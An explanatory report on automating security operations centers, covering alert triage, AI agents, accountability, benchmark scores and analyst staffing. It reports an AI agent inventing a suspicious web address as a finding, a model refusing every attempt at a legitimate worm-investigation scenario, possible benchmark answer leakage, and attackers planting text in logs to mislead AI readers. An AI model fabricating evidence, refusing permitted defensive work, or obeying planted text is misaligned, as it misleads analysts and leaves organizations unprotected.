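# Staffing cuts in automated security operations and who answers for the results

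## What does a security operations center do, and which parts are automated?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or hire a managed security provider, an outside company that does the work for them. Most of the work starts with an alert, a machine-generated notice of a possible attack. Someone then has to find out whether the attack is real.

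For a long time, analysts reviewed the alerts in a security operations center. Software now closes many alerts without a person looking at them, and in some organizations it also locks accounts and disconnects computers from the network. Employers want to know how many analysts they still need, and they also need to know who answers for the result when the software mishandles an alert.

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), published by a security training institute, found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed at all times takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks, even without absences. Ten people can keep about two analysts on duty at a time. MITRE, a US not-for-profit research company, reports in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity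 Operations Center* (2022) that SOCs most often sit under the chief information officer or the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security. MITRE also advises a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the SOC's authority, and software acting for the SOC operates under that authority.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an employee's account signs in from London at 10:15 and from New York at 10:45. Analysts call this pattern impossible travel. It is one of their most familiar alerts, and a good example because it is often harmless.

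Detection runs automatically, using rules that a security engineer writes and tunes. A log search platform, known in the industry as SIEM (security information and event management), collects activity records from across the network and runs the rules over them. *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026), a rule published by the platform maker Elastic, raises an alert when the same user signs in successfully twice within 90 minutes from places at least 500 kilometers apart, at an implied speed of 800 kilometers an hour or more. Sign-ins from London and New York half an hour apart would trigger it, because the cities are about 5,500 kilometers apart and the implied speed is 11,000 kilometers an hour.

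The alert becomes a ticket in the SOC's ticketing system, a shared queue of cases, and a tier 1 analyst picks it up. Tier 1 analysts are entry-level staff who mainly do triage, a first check after which they either close the alert or pass it on. Here the analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a virtual private network (VPN) that sends the employee's traffic out through another country, or a mobile carrier that routes a phone through a distant hub. The analyst checks who owns each internet address and whether the browser and operating system match the employee's usual ones, and asks the employee if in doubt. An address owned by a company that rents out cheap servers is a bad sign, since employees seldom sign in from such servers.

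Analysts tend to need a different system for each check. In the fourteen-month study described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in a university SOC. In a typical case, they went from outside services that rate internet addresses to the log search platform, then to a tool that matches an address to a machine, then to a portal that matches the machine to a person. They spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether the intrusion was real.

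If the New York sign-in has no innocent explanation, the ticket goes to a senior analyst at tier 2, who investigates what happened during the session. The analyst checks, for example, whether anyone opened the company's administration tools, registered a new phone for login codes, or gave an outside application permission to read mail. The analyst may also use endpoint detection software, which records what runs on each laptop and server, to see whether the employee's machine is infected. In the tier structure that *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes, tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers who have set off no alert.

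Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. For a compromised account, Elastic recommends ending all sessions, forcing a new sign-in, resetting the password and clearing the recovery methods. An application permission that the attacker obtained remains after a password reset until someone revokes it separately. Locking an intern's account disrupts little, but an analyst may want the SOC manager's agreement before locking the account that runs payroll on payday.

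In the last step, reporting, the analyst records the evidence and the decision, closes the ticket, and in serious cases drafts an account for customers and executives. The SOC manager or the CISO has to make sure all of this fits the organization's risk appetite and regulatory duties. Few analysts enjoy the writing, and several SOCs now use a language model for the first draft.

### Rules, playbooks and AI agents

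Automation reached this chain in three generations, and most SOCs now run all of them at once.

A fixed rule is a condition that someone wrote down in advance, like the 500 kilometers above. Without a person, it can only raise or suppress an alert. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues for such rules because people can inspect them, reproduce their results and test them at the boundary. For example, an engineer can feed in 499 kilometers and then 500 and watch the result change. But a plain distance rule doesn't account for VPNs, so vendors have added a great deal to it. In *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, a Microsoft employee writing as assafyatziv (2022) described how the company built a profile of each user's usual devices and places, ignored addresses that do not correspond to a physical location, and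 dropped failed logins from the calculation. These changes cut false positives (harmless activity judged to be an attack) by almost 75%.

A playbook is a prewritten sequence of response steps. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), most playbooks in use are narrative text in Word files, PDFs and internal wikis, which software cannot execute. Executable playbooks run on a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. In the London and New York case, one might look up both addresses, compare them with the company's VPN list, end the sessions if New York is not on the list, and open a ticket, all without human involvement. But somebody has to think of every branch beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance released jointly with the US agency CISA, warns that a badly configured platform may mistake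 ordinary behavior for an incident, isolate the user or machine, and disrupt the service. It therefore advises organizations without an experienced security team against buying a SOAR platform.

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps, queries tools and may act on the result. It bases each query on what the last one returned, so nobody has to write the branches. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) ran the London and New York logins through a group of such agents. One matched the alert to the impossible-travel procedure, another fetched the account's recent logins, and a third weighed distance and time against explanations such as a VPN or a phone and concluded that the alert needed action. For alerts that fit no particular procedure, the agents may recommend closing the ticket, escalating it to tier 2 or asking for more information, which is roughly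 the choice a tier 1 analyst makes.

What an agent can do without a person depends less on the model than on the tools people connect to it. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent read-only access, so it could retrieve a ticket and search the logs but not change anything. A run that went wrong wasted an investigation, but if the same model were connected to a tool that ends sessions, a bad run could lock out an employee.

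The generations also overlap more than the marketing suggests. The agents of Wei and colleagues follow fixed policies written by people. If a long-standing user removes a login safeguard, for example, the case is always escalated, regardless of other evidence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, Tim Leehealy, president of the security startup Strike48, said that the teams that get to autonomy "break the work into narrow jobs and fixed, deterministic workflow steps." Because he sells agents, his argument for giving them less freedom carries some weight.

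Agents do not solve the problem of local knowledge by themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations. One manager had watched a language model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft and nobody had given the model the backup schedule. About half of the interviewees blamed such errors on missing context rather than on the model. They are experts in security, not machine learning, so they may be wrong about the cause, but the backup example is convincing.

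### Why routine work went first

The most obvious reason for automatic closure, where software marks an alert harmless and no person looks, is the volume of alerts. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) reports on a survey of 649 North American practitioners, whose organizations reported an average of 4,330 alerts a day. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners worldwide and found an average of 2,992 a day, with 63% going unaddressed. Both companies sell remedies for the problem and relied on what respondents told them, so the daily totals deserve some suspicion, but the two surveys agree on the share of alerts left unexamined. If that share is even roughly right, many alerts closed by software would often have received no review otherwise, so comparing the software with a careful analyst makes the old arrangement look better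 than it was.

Almost all of these alerts are harmless. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If one of 10,000 alerts is real, a filter that correctly judges 99% of harmless alerts and 99% of real ones will very probably flag it, along with about 100 harmless ones. An analyst who opens a flagged alert then has about a one in a hundred chance of finding an attack, and people who see that all day stop looking closely. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure when attacks are this rare. Software that closed every alert unread would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but it would be worthless because its one mistake would be a false negative, an attack judged to be harmless.

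The work is also repetitive, which makes it easier to automate. The lookups for one impossible-travel alert are nearly the same as for the next, and programmers can automate them without settling who should make the decisions. Most of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues valued language models for repetitive, low-level tasks, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

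Turnover is also a problem. Crowley found that the most common tenure was three to five years, and 62% of SOC professionals said their organization was not doing enough to keep its best people. In the following year's survey, SANS (2026) reported that 36% of security executives said management either did not grasp the urgency of retention requests or did not engage with staffing needs at all. Habibzadeh and colleagues connect burnout and turnover to the monotony and pressure of tier 1 work, and cite an estimate that labor takes 80% of a SOC's budget. A manager who keeps losing tier 1 analysts and spends most of the budget on labor will look to automate tier 1 first.

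Speed matters at the other end of the process, in containment. Elastic's rule runs every 30 minutes, so the New York intruder may have had half an hour before the alert existed, and the ticket would then have waited in a queue. Attackers automate too, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists matching their pace among the benefits of automated response. Analysts disagree about whether the speed is worth the risk of mistakes. One whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought delay was riskier than a mistake, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another considered automated actions too dangerous. The better choice probably depends largely on whose account would be locked.

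### Where the person stands

An organization that automates any of this work must still decide where to place its remaining staff. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but three placements cover most cases.

Under prior approval, a person must approve every action before the software takes it. For the London and New York alert, the software gathers the evidence and proposes ending the sessions and resetting the password, but does neither until an analyst approves. If the alert arrives at three in the morning and the only analyst on duty is busy, the intruder keeps the account until the analyst approves the response. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* recommends that the system record the approval separately from the technical result. Otherwise, if an analyst approves a block that then fails because of a firewall error, a reviewer could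 mistake the failure for a refusal.

In exception handling, people see only the cases the software passes on. If both addresses match the employee's known VPN and phone, the software closes the alert. If the New York address belongs to a rented server and the browser is new, it ends the sessions. Anything in between goes to an analyst. The analyst never sees the closed alerts, and the quality of the result depends on where someone set the limits for automatic action.

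With later audit, the software closes the case and a person checks afterwards, perhaps by reading a sample of last week's closures. This works well for a wrongly locked account, which the auditor can restore, but does little about files an intruder has already copied.

Infosecurity Magazine reported on a Strike48 survey of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, which gives some idea of how much autonomy teams allow. In 47% of teams, people carry out the actions or approve them in advance, while 23% let agents act within defined boundaries and 30% allow high or full autonomy. These categories match the three placements only loosely, because a team may grant full autonomy and never audit anything.

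An organization can also require human approval at some steps and not others. For example, it can let software close alerts on its own but require approval before containment. This protects against wrongly locking an account but not against missing an attack, because a wrongly closed alert never reaches the approval step.

### Causing, answering and paying

Suppose the New York login came from an attacker with a stolen password, and the software closed the alert as VPN traffic because an engineer, tired of false positives, had put a whole cloud provider on the list of harmless addresses. Elastic warns against this because attackers rent servers from the same providers. Two weeks later, the attacker encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

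The attacker caused this, but so did the software that closed the alert, the engineer who widened the list, the employee who typed a password into a fake login page, and whoever decided that nobody would check a sample of the closed alerts. A cause is anything that contributed to the outcome, whether a person or a machine, and being a cause does not by itself imply blame.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept its consequences. Software can log what it did, but it can't accept consequences, so the duty has to rest on a person or an organization. In the SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, a human analyst closed each ticket and was responsible for the decision, even if the AI had supplied wrong information. Automatic closure removes that analyst. A CISO interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst,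 the SOC manager, the CISO and the vendor as candidates. Appointing someone beforehand is a partial answer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends an accountable "System Owner" who oversees and authorizes changes to the platform. That person could have to answer for a careless exemption without ever having seen the alert.

Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally accountable for decisions they share with an AI system. But an analyst who approves the software's proposed closure with a click is still the one who closed the ticket.

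Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, it depends on statutes, contracts and courts, and it need not follow either of the others. The engineer helped cause the breach but may owe nothing. The CISO may have to explain the breach to the board, and may lose the job over it, without owing anything either. The vendor's software closed the alert, but the contract may exclude or cap the vendor's payment. The company may owe its customers money for a decision that no one on its staff made.

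## How reliably does software do the routine work?

Measuring how reliably software handles alerts is harder than it sounds, because so few of the alerts are real attacks.

### Accuracy when attacks are rare

If 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, software that closes every alert unread, as in the earlier example, is 99.9% accurate but catches no attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten attacks but also sends analysts 2% of the harmless alerts, about 200, is only 98% accurate, yet SOC managers would prefer it.

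| | Closes everything | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Attacks caught | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Alerts left for people | 0 | about 209 |
| Share of those alerts that are real attacks | none | about 4% |

The two kinds of mistake also cost very different amounts. If an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss a false positive, 200 of them take about 33 hours, most of a working week. A false negative may cost nothing, because the attacker gives up or a later alert exposes the intrusion. But the company may also lose its files. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average breach costs $4.88 million. If one missed attack in 100 ends in a breach of that size, and ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10, a missed attack costs $48,800 on average, as much as 4,880 false positives.

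Both assumptions are guesses, but the calculation shows how much depends on the rarity of attacks. Having people read all 10,000 alerts would cost $100,000. That is worth the money if the alerts include ten attacks and the readers catch most of them, but not if they include only one, which is roughly the rate in the large SOC mentioned earlier.

Too many false positives may lead analysts to miss real attacks. Analysts who face a constant stream of false alarms start to suppress whole categories of alert or skim by severity score, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

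Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a filter by how much of the queue it removes at a fixed rate of missed attacks, tested on alerts that arrived after the ones it learned from. This is a sensible measure, but using it requires knowing which of the closed alerts were attacks, and in a working SOC nobody has checked them. Good evidence is scarce for the same reason. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in live operations.

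### An AI agent in a university SOC

One of the more detailed live studies comes from the university SOC where two researchers worked as tier 1 analysts. They built an AI agent called the Companion that reads a ticket, runs the usual lookups and drafts a closing report. They used it themselves, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months of the study. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

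The analysts reused some or all of the software's draft in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%), but they kept its verdict on only 67% of tickets and its recommended action on 69%. When they rejected the action, they usually kept the evidence and deleted the last few sentences. They never added a stronger action than the software had proposed.

The published counts allow a comparison of the software's verdicts with the analysts':

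| Companion's draft | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In nearly all the disagreements, the software was more suspicious than the analyst. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from the same rule, which fires when a device connects through a tunnel run by the internet company Cloudflare. That might be alarming at a bank, but university students set up such tunnels all the time. The analysts knew this, but none of the tools that the Companion could query contained that information. The researchers counted one of the seven outright reversals as a clear error, because the draft treated a known piece of malware as if it were on the machine when the alert's reference notes had mentioned it only as background. They regarded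 the other six as judgment calls.

The first row matters most for automatic closure because software with more freedom would have closed these alerts by itself. Analysts agreed with the software on all 38. Every alert may have been harmless, but the analysts had read the draft before deciding, and Banstola and colleagues warn that they were not independent judges of its accuracy. Even if all 38 verdicts were right, a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. A SOC that closes thousands of alerts a day could not accept that rate, so the study cannot show whether the reviewing analyst is needed.

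The Companion made one mistake of a kind that worries people who use language models. It invented a web address that fit the pattern and named it as suspicious, although the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The draft presented the address like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the mistake only by asking where the address came from. Two other errors, in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, were easy to spot because the tool returned an error.

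The analysts' trust depended heavily on how easily they could check the Companion's work. During the first four weeks they used it on only three tickets, because its lookup results arrived as text that the model could have made up. The researchers then had the tools capture a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not fake. Analysts kept at least some of those screenshots in 90% of later reports. By the last four weeks of the deployment, they were running almost half of the SOC's tickets through the Companion, though its investigations had barely changed.

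The time savings are plausible but uncertain. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. One closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, having earlier estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and another took 7.6 minutes against an estimated 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, no faster than that analyst's own estimate for complex tickets and much slower than the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones. All three said the Companion saved time, and the researchers used their answers and the logs to estimate a saving of 30 to 50%. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. But the times by hand are the analysts' recollections, and nobody timed similar tickets without the tool.

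The setting also limits the result. The study covered one SOC, staffed mostly by students working 10 to 20 hours a week, and the researchers were evaluating a tool they had built. Analysts chose which tickets to bring to the tool, and the 108 they brought were clearly not a random sample of the queue. They closed 24 of them as malicious, a far higher share than the one in 10,000 that the large SOC linked to real attacks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because "malicious" here includes attempts that the firewall had already blocked.

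Other studies of real security work had similar results. Singh and colleagues, as summarized by Banstola and colleagues, examined 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical records and wording their reports, and they made the decisions themselves. In another study, Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts work with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, while those that people and the model wrote together saved effort and were easier to read. Microsoft has run a randomized trial of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. Ndichu and colleagues class the trial as vendor or preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field trials.

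### What a provider counts as resolved

Arctic Wolf, a managed security provider, lets software go much further than the university did. *Arctic Wolf says AI resolves 60% of security cases* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which cover more than 11,000 organizations. Software resolved 60% of investigations without a person, people working alone handled 2%, and the two together handled the remaining 38%. About a year earlier, people alone had handled 81%, and mixed cases had made up less than 1%. If those categories cover everything, software was already resolving around 18% by itself. Software alone and software with a person have since taken over roughly equal shares of the work that people used to do alone.

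"Resolved" means that the case is closed, whether or not the closure was right, so none of these percentages is an error rate. Arctic Wolf conducts more than 200,000 investigations a week, and software closes 60% of them without a person, which is more than 120,000 closures. Even if only one in 1,000 of those were wrong, clients would receive more than 120 wrong closures a week.

As a safeguard, a component the company calls the AI Trust Engine determines which cases the agents may finish. It sends uncertain or unfamiliar ones to an analyst, whose decision feeds back into the system. This should work well when the software's confidence is low, but it does much less when the software is confident and wrong, because those cases never reach the analyst and so never produce a correction. This sorting also means that the 60% are presumably the easier cases, so there is no reason to expect the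 same performance on the other 40%.

Arctic Wolf also reports that alert volumes fell by 19% over the year while the proportion of high- and critical-severity tickets held steady, which it takes as a sign that it cut noise without missing serious threats. But if tickets fell in line with alerts, the number of serious tickets fell by about 19% as well. Clients may have faced fewer serious threats, or the software may have missed some, and the proportion would look the same either way.

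Speed is easier to document than reliability. Arctic Wolf (2026) announced in August that its software resolves many investigations in as little as 12 seconds and that customers resolve cases 26% faster than a year earlier. That speed helps when an attack is real, but the software can close a case wrongly just as quickly.

Arctic Wolf's example of an AI mistake involves another company's software. In the Asia-Pacific region, an outside consultancy's AI tool concluded that intruders had broken into a customer's systems, but Arctic Wolf's responders found no breach. This was an expensive false positive, because the customer called in an incident response team for nothing. Customers soon notice this kind of error, but a false negative may stay hidden for months, so a provider's record of known mistakes will tend to include too few false negatives.

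Arctic Wolf isn't typical either. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reported that security teams spend most of their time on reactive triage and gathering data by hand. Arctic Wolf's 60% covers investigations at one provider, while the two-thirds figure covers threats across security teams, so the two don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that buyers should be slow to treat Arctic Wolf's 60% as the industry norm.

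### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark can measure correctness because its makers know the answers in advance. Several benchmarks now cover security operations center (SOC) work, and scores vary widely with the task and the scoring method.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested AI models on two skills. For malware analysis, models read the record of what a malicious program did in a sealed test environment and answered 609 multiple-choice questions. For threat intelligence, they answered 588 questions about published reports on attackers. Questions could have several correct options, and a model got credit only for choosing exactly the correct ones. The models scored 23 to 34% on malware analysis and 43 to 53% on threat intelligence. Random guessing would score below 2%. The models tested are older than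 GPT-5, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests work closer to a tier 2 analyst's job. It uses 57 tables of security logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment and a graph, built from those logs, that links each alert to the accounts, machines and files involved. Each of its 7,542 questions gives one point on the graph as background and asks for another, which the agent has to find by querying the tables. Correct steps along the way earn partial credit. Microsoft (2025) reported that GPT-5 had the highest score, 56.2%, when set to reason at length. With less reasoning, GPT-5 scored 37.5%, according to SC Media. The best result in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 was 60.6%, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper.

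Partial credit can overstate a system's reliability, because an investigation depends on getting a series of steps right. An agent that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time completes all five in only 59% of cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), several models earned partial scores above 80% on an easy group of tasks, such as analyzing phishing emails and reading simple logs, but the best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fully solved only two of the four scenarios.

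The highest scores come from Boss of the SOC, a public exercise that the software company Splunk released in 2017. The version tested has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at the fictional Wayne Enterprises. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs and search tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. When they asked the questions again without the logs or any tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 14.6%.

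The questions and answers have been public for years, so the most likely explanation is that some models were trained on them. Kassianik and colleagues say the results are consistent with leaked answers but don't show how the models got them. Either way, a model can earn half of the top score without investigating.

Scoring can go wrong even without a leak. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examined a benchmark that has agents write searches and detection rules for attacks. The benchmark grades the rows of results that the agent pastes into its answer and never runs the agent's search. A single fully matching row can earn full marks, so a search that finds one malicious event and misses the rest may score as well as one that finds them all. The best of the 26 models scored 0.74 overall, but the benchmark does not measure the share of malicious events an agent finds, which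 is what a SOC manager would most like to know.

### Why a score is not a company's error rate

An agent whose model scored 90% on one of these tests could make mistakes on far more or far fewer than one in ten of a company's alerts, largely because the test and the company's queue contain different things. Benchmark questions mostly start from an attack that happened and test whether the agent can trace it. Almost all the alerts in the company's queue are harmless, and the common task is to recognize a nightly backup or a student's tunnel. An agent that is excellent at tracing attacks could be hopeless at this task.

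In the university study, the Companion ran for most of the deployment on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC. The same model earned 38.4% of the Boss of the SOC points in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the lowest score they reported. Yet analysts at the university reused its drafts in 91% of reports. This is partly because the university asked for something easier, a fixed set of lookups and a readable summary, and made a person responsible for every verdict. A manager who chose by benchmark score would have rejected a useful model, but one who relied on the reuse rate might trust it with decisions it is not fit to make.

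Reliability also depends on the instructions the model is given. At the university, analysts kept far more of the Companion's drafts when they had written its instructions themselves, with a median overlap between draft and final report of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original default. A model's results can also change over time. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Boss of the SOC before and after OpenAI verified their account in July 2026, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. A company relying on the first test would have overestimated the model's performance by the end of that month. The researchers could not tell whether the verification, a change on OpenAI's side or something else caused the drop.

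The software sometimes refuses a task. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with hacking, and investigating a break-in can look much like carrying one out. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to an intrusion that has already succeeded, Claude Opus 4.7 refused on every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, a worm spreading through software packages, and produced no report. The model's overall score is an average of the other nine scenarios, so it doesn't reflect these refusals. A SOC hit by such a worm would still have to investigate it.

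Benchmarks also tend to leave out attackers who know that an AI agent is reading. These attackers can plant text in an email, a file name or a log entry to mislead it.

Deason and colleagues warn against reading their scores as a forecast of accuracy in production, and suggest that organizations build test sets from their own data. This is fairly easy for false positives, since any company has plenty of harmless alerts and analysts can check a few hundred of the alerts the software escalated. Missed attacks are harder to measure. If software has closed 9,791 alerts and one was an attack, an analyst who rereads a random 100 has about a 1% chance of finding it. A company that wants to know its miss rate will probably have to stage attacks on itself and count how many the software closes.

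## How does automation change the number of analysts needed?

Software that closes 90% of a SOC's alerts does less than 90% of its analysts' work, because the alerts it closes tend to be the quick ones. A SOC that runs around the clock also needs people on duty overnight, however few alerts arrive. Both facts limit the number of jobs that automation can replace.

### The staffing formula

A SOC can estimate how many analysts its casework requires with one division:

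*analysts needed = hours of casework per day ÷ productive hours per analyst per calendar day*

Casework is the number of alerts that reach a person, multiplied by the time each one takes. Productive hours are the time an analyst has left for casework after days off and other duties, averaged over all 365 days because alerts arrive every day. A forty-hour week adds up to 2,080 hours a year. Andy's Support Notes, a newsletter about running support teams, subtracts 280 hours of time off, which leaves 1,800 hours, or 4.9 per calendar day. Analysts also write reports, attend training and brief the next shift. If they spend 65% of their working time on cases, each has 3.2 productive hours a day.

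A hypothetical SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and its analysts spend 20 minutes on each. That makes 333 hours of casework a day, so the SOC needs about 104 analysts.

The company then installs software that closes 90% of the alerts. The remaining 100 are complicated and take 45 minutes each, or 75 hours in all. Analysts also recheck 5% of the alerts the software closes, which is 45 alerts at ten minutes each, or another 7.5 hours. The SOC now needs about 26 analysts.

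The number of alerts left for people fell by 90%, but the number of analysts fell by only 75%. If the 100 complicated alerts always took 45 minutes each, the 900 simple ones took about 17 minutes each. Closing the simple ones removed 78% of the hours, and the rechecking added back a small amount of work.

In a real SOC the gap could be much wider. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a review of ways to compare security tools, reports that, according to SOC operators, tier 1 analysts spend about ten minutes on a ticketed alert and tier 2 analysts up to two hours. The paper assumes that tier 1 resolves half of the alerts and that the other half take two more hours each. On those figures, 100 alerts need about 17 hours of tier 1 work and 100 hours of work at higher tiers. If software closed exactly the 50 alerts that tier 1 used to resolve, the queue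 would shrink by half, but the hours of work would fall by only 7%.

The result also depends heavily on the time per alert, and published figures vary widely. The Western Australian government's sizing guide, WA SOC's *Baseline for Security Operations*, allows about 15 minutes per incident. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reported an average of about 75 minutes for a thorough investigation, based on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The hypothetical SOC would need 78 analysts before automation at 15 minutes per alert, and 391 at 75 minutes. Some of the variation comes from what people measure, because an analyst may spend a good part of a 75-minute investigation waiting for a reply.

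Even with the right inputs, the formula gives a minimum because it assumes that alerts arrive evenly. They come in bursts, and a team with exactly enough capacity for the average day never catches up after a bad one. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models an alert queue, with advice from managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the model, analysts spend 80% of their shift on alerts and work through them slightly faster than they arrive. When a disruption hits, managers first use the other 20%, then help clear the backlog themselves, and finally call in extra analysts. If analysts at the invented SOC spent 80% of their shift on alerts instead of 65%, it would need about 84 analysts instead of 104, but it would have less time in reserve. Expel's *Stressed SOC?*, a guide from a managed security provider, likewise sets a target utilization rate instead of counting every hour on shift as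 available for cases.

### Closing alerts or speeding them up

Software can reduce casework by closing alerts itself or by helping analysts finish them faster, but the second cuts far fewer jobs. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) estimates both effects with a cost model of a security operations center that receives 1,000 alerts a day. Older automation such as playbooks already handles most of them, and 208 reach analysts: 128 of low severity at 10 minutes each, 65 of medium severity at 30, and 15 of high severity at 60. That is about 69 hours of work a day, or 22 analysts at 3.2 productive hours each. The researchers based these times on their own experience in security operations, and senior practitioners reviewed them.

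Casoria and colleagues assume that a correct answer from a language model cuts an analyst's time on a task to 75% of the original, including the time to check the answer. A wrong answer wastes that time, and the analyst then does the whole task by hand, for a total of 175%. A model that is right 92% of the time therefore saves about 17% of the work, while one that is right 58% of the time adds about 17%. In the invented SOC, the more accurate model would reduce the number of analysts needed from 104 to about 86, assuming analysts notice every wrong answer.

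Companies that have to keep their data in-house may save nothing. I calculate from the published rates that the casework in this model costs about $4,800 a day in wages and benefits. The most accurate model that a company could run itself would save about 13% of that, roughly $630, but it needs five rented graphics processors, which cost $960 a day at $8 an hour each.

Automation saves much more when software closes cases without review. With an accurate model, a SOC can recover one-off spending of 80 to 90% of its baseline operating costs with high confidence, up from about 10% with review. But nobody then catches the model's mistakes, which may include missed attacks. Casoria and colleagues calculate that, at the average US breach cost of $10.22 million, the savings from their most accurate model would pay for about one extra breach every seven years. Few SOCs could show in advance that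 they would have fewer extra breaches than that.

### The coverage floor

Below a certain volume of alerts, the formula no longer determines the size of the team. The team still needs enough people to cover every shift, a minimum called the coverage floor. Allowing for time off, staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, so two seats take about 10 or 11, even if no alerts arrive.

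The hypothetical SOC reaches it when the software closes about 97% of alerts. As before, the table assumes that each remaining alert takes 45 minutes and that 5% of the closed alerts get a ten-minute check.

| Share of alerts software closes | Alerts left for people | Casework per day | Analysts for the casework | Analysts with two permanent seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 333 hours | 104 | 104 |
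| 90% | 100 | 83 hours | 26 | 26 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 hours | 14 | 14 |
| 98% | 20 | 23 hours | 7 | 10 or 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 16 hours | 5 | 10 or 11 |

At 98%, the casework needs about seven analysts, but the company still employs 10 or 11. Going from 98 to 99% saves no jobs, and by then the analysts spend more time checking closures than working on the remaining alerts. The estimate of 45 minutes per alert may be too low at this end of the table, because the last 20 alerts are probably the hardest. If they took more than about 75 minutes each, the workload would again exceed what the two seats can handle.

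Estimates of the minimum staffing differ. UnderDefense (2026) estimates that one seat requires five or six people after allowing for leave, sickness and training, and says that most organizations that take this seriously budget for seven or eight. Expel's *How much does it cost to build and operate a 24×7 SOC?* gives 10 to 12 analysts as the realistic minimum, because with eight, a vacation or an illness leaves somebody alone on shift. Both companies sell outsourced monitoring and benefit when an in-house SOC looks expensive, but their numbers are close to what simple arithmetic gives.

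Many SOCs already have close to the minimum number of staff they need. The baseline SOC in Crowley's 2025 survey has ten full-time staff. The median organization in Kohgadai's survey receives roughly 100 alerts a day, which at 20 minutes each is work for about ten analysts. If it wants two people on duty at all times, it will still need those ten, so automation will give them more time but won't make any of them redundant. Job cuts are much easier for large companies and for managed security providers, which pool the alerts of many clients. Arctic Wolf's 200,000 investigations a week would keep far more than two analysts busy at a time.

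A company can reduce the minimum number of analysts it needs by shortening its staffed hours. Keeping two analysts on duty from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays requires only about four employees, if software handles the nights and calls someone about uncertain cases. But the software then has to isolate machines and lock accounts at night without prior approval.

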